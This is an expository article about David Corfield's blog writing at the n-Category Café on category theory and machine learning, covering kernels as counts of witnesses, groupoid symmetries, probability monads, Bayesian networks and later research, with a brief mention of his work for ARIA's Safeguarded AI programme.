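# David Corfield's writing on machine learning, category theory and Safeguarded AI at the n-Category Café

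## David Corfield, the n-Category Café and the ideas his posts assume

David Corfield is a British philosopher of mathematics who has written since 2006 about what category theory could offer machine learning. Category theory studies things through the connections between them and how those connections combine when one follows another. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote the rule. Corfield published most of his early thoughts on connecting the two fields at the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy that he helped to start. By early 2025 he was also working for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme in which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) seeks mathematical guarantees about AI systems.

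Corfield studied mathematics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in the philosophy of science and mathematics at King's College London in 1996. He came to machine learning through a job at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, Germany. Corfield (2021) recalled in *Causality in Machine Learning* that he was a "philosopher embedded with a machine learning group" there when the Café opened in 2006. A few months later, in *Category Theoretic Probability Theory*, Corfield (2007) described statistical learning theory as his day job and the subjects of the Café as his hobby. Statistical learning theory is the study of when a rule found from a sample will hold for new cases.

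He moved to the University of Kent in 2007. He taught logic and the philosophy of mathematics, science and medicine there and co-directed the Centre for Reasoning, according to the university's staff profile, *Dr David Corfield*. His position looked insecure by March 2023, when he wrote in *Philosophical Perspectives on Category Theory* (2023) of "storm clouds" over the humanities division and of inducements for staff to leave. He left in July 2024. In February 2025 the mathematical physicist John Baez, another founder of the Café, listed him in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) as an independent researcher with ARIA funding. Charles University's lecture notice *Pozvánka na přednášku „Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory“* (2026) announced a grant to bring him to its Faculty of Mathematics and Physics in Prague for two years, and he started there in September 2026.

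His main books are *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* (2003); *Why Do People Get Ill?* (2007, with Darian Leader), on psychosomatic medicine; and *Modal Homotopy Type Theory* (2020), where he proposes a logic drawn from recent work on the foundations of mathematics as a tool for philosophers. Corfield notes on his nLab page, *David Corfield*, that the tenth chapter of the 2003 book covers higher-dimensional category theory, so his interest in it predates his job in Tübingen.

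Corfield's machine learning posts of 2006 and 2007 are unusual as philosophy because they were addressed to outsiders. Looking back in 2021, he asked whether philosophers should stick to making sense of what has already happened, mostly for each other, or also approach outsiders with a "you people might want to take a look at this". Baez replied that a retreat into commentary "would be tragic", but that he had almost despaired of philosophy helping with important problems in science, partly because scientists don't listen much to philosophers. Corfield was less gloomy and pointed to good exchanges between philosophers and some parts of biology. He thought young philosophers should look at applied category theory (the use of category theory outside pure mathematics) because it takes up topics central to philosophy with different tools, though few of them will have met those tools. In *Applied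 Category Theory*, slides for a talk in June 2023, Corfield (2023) judged that a philosophy student is likely to encounter propositional, first-order and modal logic, unlikely to encounter type theory, and "extremely unlikely" to encounter category theory.

### The Café and its comments

Baez, Corfield and Urs Schreiber created the blog in 2006, according to *n-Category Café* (2023), an entry in nLab, a wiki that developed around the same group of people. Schreiber is a mathematician whose work borders on theoretical physics. The n in the name refers to n-categories, which have connections between connections, up to n levels. The founders wrote the early posts under their own names, and other mathematicians have since joined them.

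A good part of the argument in Corfield's posts is in the comments. The posts are often sketches that end in questions, and the people who answered included specialists. Philip Dawid, a statistician, commented on the first probability post that he was out of his mathematical depth but "convinced there is something in it", and supplied references. Two days later, Corfield (2007) opened *Category Theoretic Probability Theory II* by saying that Dawid's comment had encouraged him to go on. Corfield's plainest account of how a machine learns from examples is also in a comment, a reply to Schreiber, who had said he did not follow the post.

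Corfield's main post on category theory and machine learning, from September 2007, was still drawing comments in 2025. In February 2024 he added that the field had "come quite a way", and in June 2025 a reader asked whether category theory could help to interpret neural networks. Baez had no idea, but hoped someone was thinking about it. Under the 2021 post on causality, a commenter, Boryslaw Paulewicz, pointed out that causal inference researchers already had a formal theory of Corfield's topic, which they called transportability. Corfield agreed. He then noticed that the researchers behind that theory had cited a chapter by Amos Storkey from the same volume as his own chapter on the subject, and that Storkey's chapter had 240 citations while his had none.

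The comments are informal, though, and some contain mistakes. In the second probability thread, one participant wrote that by Laplace's rule of succession, a first toss of heads makes heads less likely on the next toss. Toby Bartels asked within an hour and a half whether this was backwards, and it was. If one starts with no idea of a coin's bias, a first head raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3.

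### Who wrote what, and when

Corfield's posts on these subjects came in a burst between December 2006 and September 2007, with two returns much later.

- **13 December 2006.** Corfield (2006), in *Back from NIPS 2006*, reported on a machine learning conference in Vancouver and its workshops in Whistler. Even ordinary category theory, he wrote, would be a challenge to fit into machine learning.
- **7 and 13 February 2007.** The two posts on probability theory concern a way to handle probability distributions, and distributions over distributions, with category theory.
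- **Around the same time.** Corfield wrote on infinite-dimensional exponential families. An exponential family is a set of probability distributions that share one algebraic form, as the bell curves do.
- **25 and 28 June 2007.** Corfield (2007), in *Kernels in Machine Learning I*, and its sequel, *Kernels in Machine Learning II* (2007), took up the functions that score how similar two inputs are.
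- **5 September 2007.** Corfield (2007), in *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, gathered his suggestions in one place and warned against expecting an imminent breakthrough.
- **8 November 2021.** *Causality in Machine Learning* looks back at the Tübingen years.
- **6 March 2023.** *Philosophical Perspectives on Category Theory* is a short announcement of an online talk, with some reflections on a career spent promoting the subject.

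Baez, not Corfield, wrote the Café's posts on Safeguarded AI. *Category Theorists in AI* appeared on 17 February 2025 and *Safeguarded AI Meeting* on 14 August. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* followed that November on Azimuth, Baez's own blog. These posts don't represent the views of Corfield, who works for Safeguarded AI, whereas Baez has "decided not to be part of this project" and watches it with mixed emotions.

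Corfield commented on the February post, describing some of his work for ARIA, linking to notes for a talk, and offering to open a thread if people wanted to discuss it. No such thread has come to light, nor has any Café post by Corfield on AI from 2025 or 2026. He did not comment under Baez's August post. He discussed the mathematics elsewhere. In May 2025 he asked questions on the Category Theory Zulip server, a chat forum, under the heading *Category-theoretic probability* (2025), and in early 2026 he spoke in Prague and at the Topos Institute's *Oxford Seminar / Categorical systems theory* (2026). The available sources for these years are comments, slides and abstracts, which are shorter than his old posts and leave more of the reasoning unstated.

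### Categories, composition and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose to give an arrow from A to C. A chain of three arrows must give the same result however it is bracketed, and every object must have an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged.

Paul Smith, a commenter on the September 2007 post, gave an example of a category. Its objects are the real numbers, and it has one arrow from x to y whenever x ≤ y. The arrows from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 9 compose to an arrow from 2 to 9, which is the fact that 2 ≤ 9. The identity arrow on 2 is the fact that 2 ≤ 2. The integers form a category in the same way.

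A functor is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves identities and composition. The inclusion of the integers in the real numbers is a functor. For example, it sends the integers 2 and 5 to the real numbers 2 and 5, and 2 ≤ 5 remains true. Squaring is not a functor from the ordered real numbers to themselves, because there is an arrow from −3 to 1 but no arrow from 9 to 1, their squares.

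Smith's reason for choosing this example was what happens on the way back. Nothing can reverse the inclusion exactly, since 2.5 is not an integer, but rounding comes close, and it does so in two ways. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down and ⌈x⌉ for x rounded up. Then for every integer n and real number x,

n ≤ x exactly when n ≤ ⌊x⌋, and x ≤ n exactly when ⌈x⌉ ≤ n.

Rounding down and rounding up are also functors. Category theorists call rounding down the right adjoint of the inclusion and rounding up its left adjoint. In the same thread, Baez called an adjoint functor "the best possible reply to an impossible demand".

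Ordered numbers form a thin category, which has at most one arrow from any object to any other. In other categories there are usually many. In his Prague lecture, *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield (2025) used the example of sets, with functions as the arrows (the title page is dated 3 February 2025, but he gave the lecture on 3 February 2026). One function places a sample of people within a population, and another assigns each member of the population an age. Composing the two gives the ages of the people in the sample.

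Category theory has spread largely because it deals with composition. According to the rough chronology in Corfield's June 2023 slides, mathematicians have used it since the 1940s, logicians since the 1960s, computer scientists since the 1970s and physicists since the 1980s. Applied category theory dates from the 2010s, and its topics range from causality and neural networks to epidemiology and robotics. Researchers in all these areas want to connect systems in series, in parallel or one inside another, and to reason about the whole from its parts. By this chronology, Corfield wrote his 2007 posts some years before there was much of an applied field to join, which partly explains why they are tentative.

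### Learning from labelled examples

The machine learning in the posts is mostly supervised learning, in which a program receives examples together with the right answers. Corfield explained it with handwritten digits. An image of a digit, divided into 30 × 30 pixels, can be written as a list of 900 numbers that record how grey each pixel is, or geometrically as a point in a space of 900 dimensions. In a version with only two classes, every image shows a 0 or a 1, and the training data are images that someone has labelled correctly. The program must use them to find a classifier, a function that takes any list of 900 numbers and returns a 0 or a 1. The aim is for the classifier to do well on images that were not in the training data.

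A program can classify its training data perfectly and still do badly on new data. Corfield compared this danger, called overfitting, to fitting polynomials of any degree to a finite set of points. Suppose that ten measurements lie near a straight line, with small errors. Some polynomial of degree nine or less passes through all ten exactly, but it may swing far from the line between the points and beyond them, because it fits the errors as well as the trend. There are very many ways to separate a few hundred points in 900 dimensions, so a program that may choose any of them runs the same risk, and some further principle has to narrow the choice. The method in Corfield's post picks the boundary that is farthest from the nearest training examples. If that distance is large, a new 0 that differs a little from the old ones should still fall on the right side.

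In his answer to Schreiber, Corfield stated the underlying assumption that the training images come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will later have to classify. The workshop where he spoke in December 2006 was about what to do when this assumption fails. People deal with such cases all the time. Corfield wrote that someone who has never been to Africa or seen a rainforest may come across an unfamiliar animal there suckling its young and at once be confident of a great deal about its anatomy. That person is drawing on background knowledge, and Corfield asked how to give a machine such knowledge without writing out every fact by hand.

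Background knowledge can matter even when the source of the data stays the same. Another example from his 2006 post has two interlocking crescents of points, with one point in the first crescent labelled red and one point in the second labelled blue. A person would colour the whole first crescent red and the whole second crescent blue. The usual algorithms, if they rely only on the labelled points, draw a straight line halfway between those two points. The line cuts through the crescents because the algorithms don't assume that points which cluster together tend to share a label.

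The digits raise the same difficulty. Suppose a 1 is drawn as an upright stroke, two pixels wide and twenty high, and then moved two pixels to the right. The old and new strokes share no dark pixels, so 80 of the 900 numbers change, whereas altering a single pixel changes only one. The shifted 1 is therefore a long way from the original in the 900-dimensional space, though anybody would still read it as a 1, and the data contain nothing to indicate that a shift leaves the digit the same. With enough training images this may not matter, since one of them will probably be close to the new image. Researchers had also found that adding shifted copies of the most informative training images made classifiers more accurate, although some thought the trick ad hoc. Corfield preferred to build the invariance into the measure of similarity itself.

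## June 2007: similarity measures in machine learning as counts of witnesses

Machine learning researchers call a similarity measure a kernel. It is a function K that takes two inputs, x and y, and returns a number that is usually larger the more alike they are. Most of Corfield's colleagues in Tübingen worked with kernels. He opened his first post about them, on 25 June 2007, by saying that he kept feeling "small twinges of familiarity" between the machine learning literature and what went on at the Café. He wrote the post to clarify the connection for himself.

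### From kernels to classifiers

A kernel must satisfy two conditions. It must be symmetric, so that K(x, y) = K(y, x), and it must be positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, x_N and any real numbers c₁, …, c_N,

Σ c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0, with the sum over all i and j.

The second condition guarantees that K is an inner product in disguise. There is a map φ from the inputs to a Hilbert space H (a space with lengths and angles, possibly of infinite dimension) such that

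K(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product, the general form of the dot product of two lists of numbers. One half of this is easy to check. If K is an inner product, the sum above is the squared length of the vector Σ c_i φ(x_i), so it can't be negative. For the other half, φ(x) can be the function K(x, ·), which gives the similarity of x to every other input.

A small example shows why such a map is useful. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and that −2 and 2 have the label +1 while 0 has the label −1. No single cut-off on the number line separates the labels. If each number x is mapped to the point φ(x) = (x, x²) in the plane, the three inputs become (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0), and the horizontal line at height 2 separates them. The method in Corfield's post, called a support vector machine, would choose this line because, of all the separating lines, it is the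 farthest from the nearest points. In more dimensions it chooses a hyperplane. On the original number line, the boundary is the two points −√2 and √2, so a flat boundary in H can be a complicated one among the original inputs.

The program never needs to calculate φ, because it can do all its work with values of K. In the example K(x, y) = xy + x²y². The trained classifier has the form

f(x) = Σ c_i K(x_i, x),

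where the x_i are training examples and the c_i are weights that the program has found. With weights of 1/16 on both −2 and 2, f(x) comes to x²/2, and the program labels x as +1 when f(x) is above 1. Corfield compared the sum to a vote in which a handful of labelled examples each have a say on the new input, according to how much it resembles them.

A support vector machine gives most training examples a weight of zero. The handful with nonzero weights, which lie nearest the boundary, are the support vectors. Dave Tweed, a commenter who worked on computer vision, found it odd that the other examples had no influence. Corfield replied that this comes from the way the method penalises errors. Gaussian processes, the Bayesian counterpart, use every example but require a lot of computation.

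All this leaves open which K to use. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between x and y, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Corfield's complaint was that it gives an odd notion of similarity for images. Count a dark pixel as 1 and a white one as 0, and let σ² be 20. The upright 1 and its shifted copy, which differ in 80 pixels, then have a similarity of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Altering one pixel of the original leaves a similarity of 0.95. A completely blank image differs from the original in only 40 pixels and scores 0.14, so by this measure a blank page is more like the 1 than the shifted 1 is.

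He later added that the classifier would work just as well if someone applied the same permutation to the 900 pixels of every image. This leaves every distance between images unchanged, so the Gaussian kernel contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

### Counting pairs of words

Three days later, in *Kernels in Machine Learning II*, Corfield described a simpler kernel for comparing documents. It uses a dictionary of informative words, which excludes words like "and" and "the". φ sends each document to the list of how often each dictionary word occurs in it, and K is the dot product of two such lists. The kernel ignores word order, hence the name "bag of words". A program could use it to sort news pages into business and sport, since two sports pages will usually share more dictionary words than a sports page and a business page. Training on many pages guards against coincidences,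 such as footballers called Broker and Price, whose names could be mistaken for business terms.

His worked example represented songs as word counts. With the dictionary (happy, hand, dear, elephant), the full text of "Happy Birthday" becomes (4, 0, 1, 0). The kernel of the song with itself is 4² + 1² = 17. This is also the number of ways to pick two occurrences of the same dictionary word, one from each copy of the song. The four occurrences of "happy" in each copy give 16 pairs, and the single "dear" in each gives one more. "I Want to Hold Your Hand" repeats "hand" but has none of the other dictionary words, so its kernel with "Happy Birthday" is 0.

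The pairs interested Corfield because they form a span. A span from a set X to a set Y is a third set S with a map to each, so every element of S is a witness linking an element of X to an element of Y. He recalled an example of Baez's in which each Russian has a favourite French man and a favourite English woman, and so links the two. The span records how many Russians link a given man and woman, while an ordinary relation records only whether any do.

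In Corfield's span, X and Y are both the set of documents, and S contains every pair of occurrences of the same dictionary word. For example, "computer" as word 56 of document 42 and "computer" as word 91 of document 65 make up one element of S. One map sends it to document 42 and the other to document 65. If the i-th dictionary word occurs m_i times in the first document and n_i times in the second, it supplies m_i n_i witnesses, and the total is

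Σ m_i n_i = K(42, 65).

The kernel matrix is the table of these totals, with a row and a column for each document.

Tweed had trouble with this for several days. He took "kernel matrix" to mean a table with a row and a column for each word in the dictionary, which one multiplies by the word counts of two documents to get their similarity. He therefore thought the (42, 65) entry concerned the 42nd and 65th words, and couldn't see what it had to do with the size of S. Corfield explained that his rows and columns were documents. Tweed then looked the term up, found that Corfield's usage was standard, and offered "a big apology". They had agreed about the kernel all along, since Tweed's table for the bag of words is the identity matrix and gives the same similarities.

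The span describes the bag-of-words kernel exactly and shows what each entry of the matrix counts. It doesn't change what a program does, because the same numbers go into the same support vector machine. It also covers few kernels as it stands, because counts are whole numbers and kernels such as the Gaussian take fractional values.

Not every count of witnesses gives a kernel, either. Corfield imagined a more elaborate measure in which "beef" in one document and "pork" in another would also count as a witness. Suppose every word matches itself, "beef" matches "pork", and "pork" matches "ham", but "beef" does not match "ham". Take three one-word documents, "beef", "pork" and "ham", with weights 1, −1 and 1. The sum that must not be negative for a kernel is then 3 − 4 = −1. With the original bag of words, the sum is never negative because it is a sum of squares, one for each dictionary word.

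### Local symmetries and groupoids

Corfield ended the second post by saying it would be fun to find a machine learning kernel that used spans of groupoids instead of spans of sets. A groupoid is a category in which every arrow can be reversed. It can record symmetries that apply to some things in a set and not others, whereas a group's symmetries apply to everything in the set. The idea came from Baez's "Tale of Groupoidification", a series about replacing vector spaces and matrices with groupoids and spans.

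Tweed had given a good example under the first post. He sometimes put a bar through his z's, to distinguish them from 2's, and sometimes didn't. A z is still a z with or without the bar, so if a barred letter otherwise looks like an unbarred z in the training data, that should be strong evidence that it is a z too. Some people bar their 7's, so adding or removing a bar should be allowed for 7's as well. But removing a bar must not be allowed for +, because it would leave |. In a groupoid of written characters, there would be arrows in both directions between the two forms of z, and between the two forms of 7, but none between + and |.

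Corfield asked whether small rotations of a digit were another case. They are, if the rotations are restricted. If every small rotation of every image counted as a symmetry, enough of them in a row would turn a 6 into a 9. Admitting only 6's that lean at most, say, 20 degrees from upright avoids this, with an arrow for each rotation that takes one admitted image to another. These arrows can be composed and reversed, so they form a groupoid, although no nontrivial rotation keeps every admitted image within the limit.

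Tweed wanted to fuse such rules with the classifier itself but had "no idea how", and how a program might learn them was a further question. Schreiber suggested replacing the kernel's pair of sets with a span of groupoids, which he called a wild guess.

Baez was more encouraging. He wrote that if someone infers an object's position from a scene, then translating the scene should shift the inferred position by the same amount. The witnessed relations should therefore respect the symmetry, and relations of this sort are spans of groupoids. His example was the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans. In the plane, it turns a function g on points into a function on lines, whose value at each line is the integral of g along that line. The span relates the set of points to the set of lines, and its witnesses are the pairs (x, y) in which the point x lies on the line y. Applying the same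 rigid motion to a point and a line doesn't change whether the point lies on the line, so the span respects the rigid motions of the plane.

Baez admitted that the example was degenerate, since a point and a line have at most one witness between them. For machine learning it has another drawback. The kernel here is an integral kernel, a function K(x, y) that turns one function into another by

(Tg)(y) = ∫ K(x, y) g(x) dx,

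and it relates points to lines. It doesn't score the similarity of two inputs of the same kind. Baez (2007) went on with the serial that August and explained how to turn a span of groupoids into an operator between vector spaces, but this did not supply a classifier either. In September, Corfield still called the link between kernels and groupoids a "speculative thought".

A commenter called Mark pointed to work that was further along. Risi Kondor, a machine learning researcher, had just given a tutorial on group-theoretic methods, and had shown how to make a kernel for digits that is unaffected by shifts and rotations. Mark mentioned that Kondor used the bispectrum, which is easiest to follow for shifts alone. Write an image as a sum of waves, where F(k) is the strength and phase of the wave with frequency k. A shift by s multiplies F(k) by e^(−iks), so it leaves the product

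F(k) F(l) F(k + l)*

unchanged, where the star means the complex conjugate: the first two factors contribute e^(−i(k+l)s) and the third cancels it. A kernel that compares these products gives the shifted 1 the same score as the original, provided the stroke stays clear of the edge. This answers Corfield's complaint about the Gaussian kernel, and it does so with ordinary groups.

### The post on learning the kernel

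Corfield's first post had ended by suggesting that a program might learn the kernel from data. One could tune a few parameters, such as σ. He preferred to choose the kernel the way kernel methods choose a classifier, by searching a very large space with a penalty on complicated choices. He promised "more on this next time", and on 4 July he said he was leading up to a paper by Kondor and Jebara on hyperkernels. *Learning the Kernel with Hyperkernels* (Ong, Smola and Williamson, 2005) had set up a Hilbert space whose elements are kernels, so that a program can choose a kernel by much the same kind of optimisation as it uses to find a classifier.

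In his next post, *Kernels in Machine Learning III*, Corfield (2007) turned to a different subject, overfitting, and explained it by analogy with heat flow. Training points labelled +1 start at a high temperature and those labelled −1 at a low one. Heat flows for a fixed time, and every other point is then classified by whether it ends up above or below zero. Extreme starting temperatures will fit any labels, because each training point stays hot or cold whatever its neighbours' temperatures. If modest temperatures also classify the training data correctly, there is more reason to trust the result. The post received no comments.

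The Café's archive for July 2007 has no fourth post on kernels. In April 2021, when Urs Schreiber (2021) started an nLab page on kernel methods, Corfield copied the three posts into its discussion thread to see whether anything was worth keeping. The copy still includes his promise of more next time, so he seems never to have written a fourth.

### Symmetry in neural networks

Researchers later built symmetry into machine learning, mostly in neural networks, which pass an input through successive layers of adjustable calculations. The usual requirement is equivariance, which means that transforming the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then transforming the output. A convolutional network meets this requirement for shifts of an image, at least away from the edges, because it applies the same small filter at every position.

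*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions (2025)* traces how this spread to other symmetries. In 2016 Cohen and Welling designed networks for symmetries of the pixel grid, including quarter turns, and others extended the method to rotations in three dimensions. In 2018 Kondor, whose tutorial Mark had recommended, and Trivedi proved that for compact groups, such as the rotations, every equivariant linear map is a convolution. Building the symmetry in has an advantage over training on transformed copies, because a network can learn a symmetry perfectly on its training data and still fail to respect it on new data, as *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) points out. But building in the wrong symmetry can make results worse, so *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) treats Tweed's other problem, how to learn symmetries from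 data, as an important topic in its own right.

These networks relied on groups. Groupoids came in much later, and there is no sign that they came by way of the Café. *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) develops a theory for smooth groupoids and only expects applications to follow. Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo (2026), in *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks*, went as far as a working system. They started from the fact that most rigid motions of the plane don't map a rectangle to itself, though they may map one part of it to another. Their groupoid keeps these partial motions and distinguishes points in the interior from points on an edge or at a corner. In the simplest case, where the network has a single number at each point, a layer with kernel K is equivariant exactly when

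K(τ(y), τ(x)) = K(y, x)

for every admissible partial motion τ and almost every pair of points that it moves.

In their experiments, the new networks improved accuracy by at least a factor of ten over the other models tested. The experiments used synthetic problems and problems from physics on a rectangle, and in one of them the true solution lacked some of the partial symmetries that the network imposed. The result is still the closest thing so far to what Tweed wanted, a groupoid inside the learning method. However, its K is an integral kernel like that of the Radon transform, not the similarity score that Corfield had hoped to get from a span of groupoids.

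## September 2007 to 2024: his suggestions for category theory in machine learning, and their results

On 5 September 2007, Corfield posted *Category Theory in Machine Learning* in reply to someone who had asked whether category theory might be useful in machine learning. He began by saying he didn't want to give the impression "that there are signs of any imminent breakthrough". He discussed half a dozen areas where categories might be useful, from probability to quantum field theory, and concluded that none was certain to work. He doubted that the subject was even as far along as category theory in mathematical physics had been in 1993.

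### Distributions over distributions

Probability theory seemed to Corfield one of the most promising routes, partly because he found the mathematics of Bayesian machine learning more beautiful than that of statistical learning theory. In Bayesian machine learning, a program gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as data come in. Another reason was that Bayesians often put probability distributions on probability distributions, and category theory already had a construction for this, the probability monad he had discussed in his February posts.

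Suppose that a coin is equally likely to have a 0.3 or a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Each of these is a distribution on {heads, tails}, and the uncertainty about which one is correct is a distribution over distributions. Averaging turns the two levels into one:

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6.

A probability monad does this for spaces in general. It sends a space X to the space P(X) of probability distributions on X. It also includes an averaging map from P(P(X)) to P(X), and a map from X to P(X) that sends each point to the distribution that puts all its probability on that point. When there are three levels, as with a random choice between bags of coins, the result must be the same whether one averages first within the bags or first over them.

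Bayesians keep the upper level because averaging loses information. A coin known to have a 0.6 chance of heads lands heads twice in a row with probability 0.36. For the uncertain coin, that probability is (0.09 + 0.81)/2 = 0.45, and seeing one head raises the chance of another from 0.6 to 0.75.

The monad also produces a category. An arrow h from X to Y assigns to each x a distribution on Y, and one composes it with an arrow k from Y to Z by averaging over the points in between:

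(k ∘ h)(x, C) = ∫ k(y, C) h(x, dy),

where C is a region of Z. Corfield took his version from the computer scientist Prakash Panangaden, who lets the probabilities add up to less than 1, and asked what this gained. In the comments he suggested an answer himself. A random process may send its input either out to Y or back into X for another round, and the missing probability is then the chance that it never comes out.

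Statisticians already had some of this. In a comment, Dawid pointed to a book by N. N. Chentsov, first published in Russian in 1972. A later commenter, Ralph Wojtowicz, noted that Chentsov's "category of statistical decisions" was the same as the category that William Lawvere and Michèle Giry had described, and thought Chentsov had found it independently.

Culbertson and Sturtz took up the suggestion in *Bayesian Machine Learning via Category Theory* (2013), crediting "the denizens at the n-category cafe blog" with speculating about such methods as early as 2007. They worked out Bayesian supervised learning in this category. A prior is an arrow from a one-point space to the space of hypotheses, a second arrow runs from hypotheses to data, and learning means finding an arrow back from data to hypotheses. They recovered familiar methods, such as Gaussian processes and the Kalman filter (which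 tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements), and acknowledged that the results "will come as no surprise to ML professionals".

Corfield had mentioned Dirichlet processes as an example. Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson (2021), whose survey has the same title as his post, describe Bart Jacobs's work on the finite version, Dirichlet distributions. Suppose a coin has given three heads and one tail. One way to learn from this is to estimate the chance of heads as 3/4. Another is to form a Dirichlet distribution over all the possible chances, which the monad's averaging map sends to the same 3/4. But 3,000 heads and 1,000 tails also average to 3/4, so that number alone can't distinguish the two cases, even though another head should change the estimate much less in the second.

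The survey refers to Corfield's own reading list for the wider literature on categories and probability. Much of this work aims to prove theorems from a few axioms. In Tobias Fritz's Markov categories, for instance, arrows behave like random functions, and every object can be copied and discarded. An arrow is deterministic if running it once and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running it on each copy. Rolling a die fails this test, because copying one roll always gives two equal numbers while rolling twice usually doesn't. nLab lists results since proved in this style, including versions of the ergodic decomposition theorem, which splits a system's long-run behaviour into parts that cannot be split further. These results advance probability theory but don't by themselves make a program learn better.

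### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Corfield brought in these networks simply because a category is also a kind of directed graph. He recalled once trying to think of Bayesian networks as forming a symmetric monoidal category, in which arrows can run side by side as well as end to end.

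In the network rain → traffic → late, suppose it rains on 30% of days. Traffic is heavy on 80% of wet days and 30% of dry ones, and a commuter is late on 50% of days with heavy traffic and 10% of other days. Composing the first two tables gives heavy traffic on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45% of days, and composing the result with the third table gives a late commuter on 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 28% of days. If the rain also wets the grass, one must copy the value of "rain" and send it down two arrows side by side, so end-to-end composition is not enough.

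By 2013 Brendan Fong had made this precise. As Shiebler and colleagues explain, the graph in Fong's construction generates a symmetric monoidal category, which records only how the variables are connected. A functor from this category to the category of random functions then supplies the tables, so choosing such a functor amounts to choosing a Bayesian network on that graph.

So Corfield's idea was sound, but according to the survey, Fong left out how to reason backwards from effects and how to learn the network from data. The functor only predicts effects from causes, as in the 28% above. If the commuter is late, the chance that it rained is 0.3 × 0.42/0.28 = 45%, and calculating this takes Bayes' rule as well as composition. Others have since added to the theory, and nLab lists a 2022 criterion for reading independence off the wiring and 2025 work on updating. Statisticians could already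 do both for ordinary networks.

### Many weights, one function

The post's third substantial suggestion was about neural networks. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had argued that kernel methods were too shallow for the tasks machines needed to perform, and advocated networks with many layers. Corfield noted that small changes to such a network's weights (the numbers it adjusts in training) may make a large difference to its performance, and that many settings of the weights can give the same function. Sumio Watanabe was studying this with singularity theory, and Corfield thought category theory should turn up in that kind of mathematics.

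The difficulty appears even in a network with two weights, which multiplies its input x by b and then by a to give abx. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x. The weights that give 6x form a smooth curve, the hyperbola ab = 6, whereas those that give the zero function form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at a singularity at the origin. Moving both weights from 0 to 0.1 changes the multiplier by 0.01, while moving from (5, 0) to (5, 0.1) changes it by 0.5. Standard statistical theory assumes that different parameters give different distributions and that the error near the best setting is shaped like a bowl, but neither assumption holds here.

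Watanabe's approach grew into a field called singular learning theory, which draws mainly on algebraic geometry. Singularity theory isn't one of the three areas in the 2021 survey, which are gradient-based learning, probability, and invariance. Category theorists came to study how weights determine functions in a different way, using a construction called Para, which Crescenzi (2024) reviews in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*. In Para, an arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a space of weights and f takes a weight and an input to an output. Arrows between these arrows translate one set of weights into another. In the example, (a, b) ↦ ab translates the two-weight network into the network cx with the single weight c. This shows why (2, 3) and (1, 6) agree, but not how the crossing affects learning, which is what Watanabe wanted to know.

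### A solution in search of problems

Several commenters in 2007 were more ambitious than Corfield. Dan Piponi liked the idea that all forms of generalisation are adjunctions, because an adjunction finds the best way to represent an object of one category by an object of another. Paul Smith gave the example of rounding a real number down or up to an integer. Baez agreed that the idea fit approximation but wasn't convinced that it explained analogy, which he saw as finding one side of a square of arrows from the other three. Corfield proposed spans instead, so that "Childhood is to old age as morning is to evening" would come from mapping a single pattern, •→•, once into a life and once into a day.

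Two years later J-L Delatre came across the thread and wrote that category theory gave him the weird feeling of being "a solution in search of problems". A commenter called bane replied that there were so many educated guesses about the next step in machine learning that few compelling theories used category theory yet. He added that practitioners usually want a model no more general than the problem requires, because this makes it easier to learn from limited data. Delatre then said that there was no shortage of mathematics for problems that were already well defined, and that the hard part was getting from vague, raw data to a well-defined problem.

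Shiebler and colleagues give some evidence on each side. In 2021 they still called the role of category theory in machine learning research "nascent", and wrote that it had not yet become the unifying force it could be. They reported that work on gradients and work on probability were "largely disjoint", and that very little work addressed whether the generalised learning methods converge. Much of the work they survey redescribes known algorithms, such as backpropagation, which works out how to adjust a network's weights by passing errors back through its layers. In the categorical description, each layer is a pair of maps, one forwards and one backwards, and the chain rule of calculus determines how the pairs compose.

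A redescription can still be informative, as in a treatment of clustering that the survey reports. Clustering sorts unlabelled points into groups, and in this treatment a good method should be a functor. If the points are moved without increasing any distance, those that were in the same group should stay together. Single linkage, which joins any two points connected by a chain of short steps, meets this condition, but the popular k-means method, which minimises the spread within a fixed number of groups, does not. With two groups, k-means splits the points 0, 1 and 10 into {0, 1} and {10}. Moving the last point from 10 to 1.5 brings it closer to both of the others, but the groups become {0} and {1, 1.5}, which separates 0 from 1.

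The survey also includes a few practical gains. Pim de Haan and colleagues used category theory explicitly to design more flexible networks for graph data. Earlier networks applied the same transformation to every graph, whereas theirs can treat different graphs differently, provided that relabelling a graph's nodes doesn't affect the outcome. Shiebler's own method for combining clusterings made at different settings can do better than picking the single best setting. These results improve particular methods and are much narrower in scope than Piponi's account of all generalisation.

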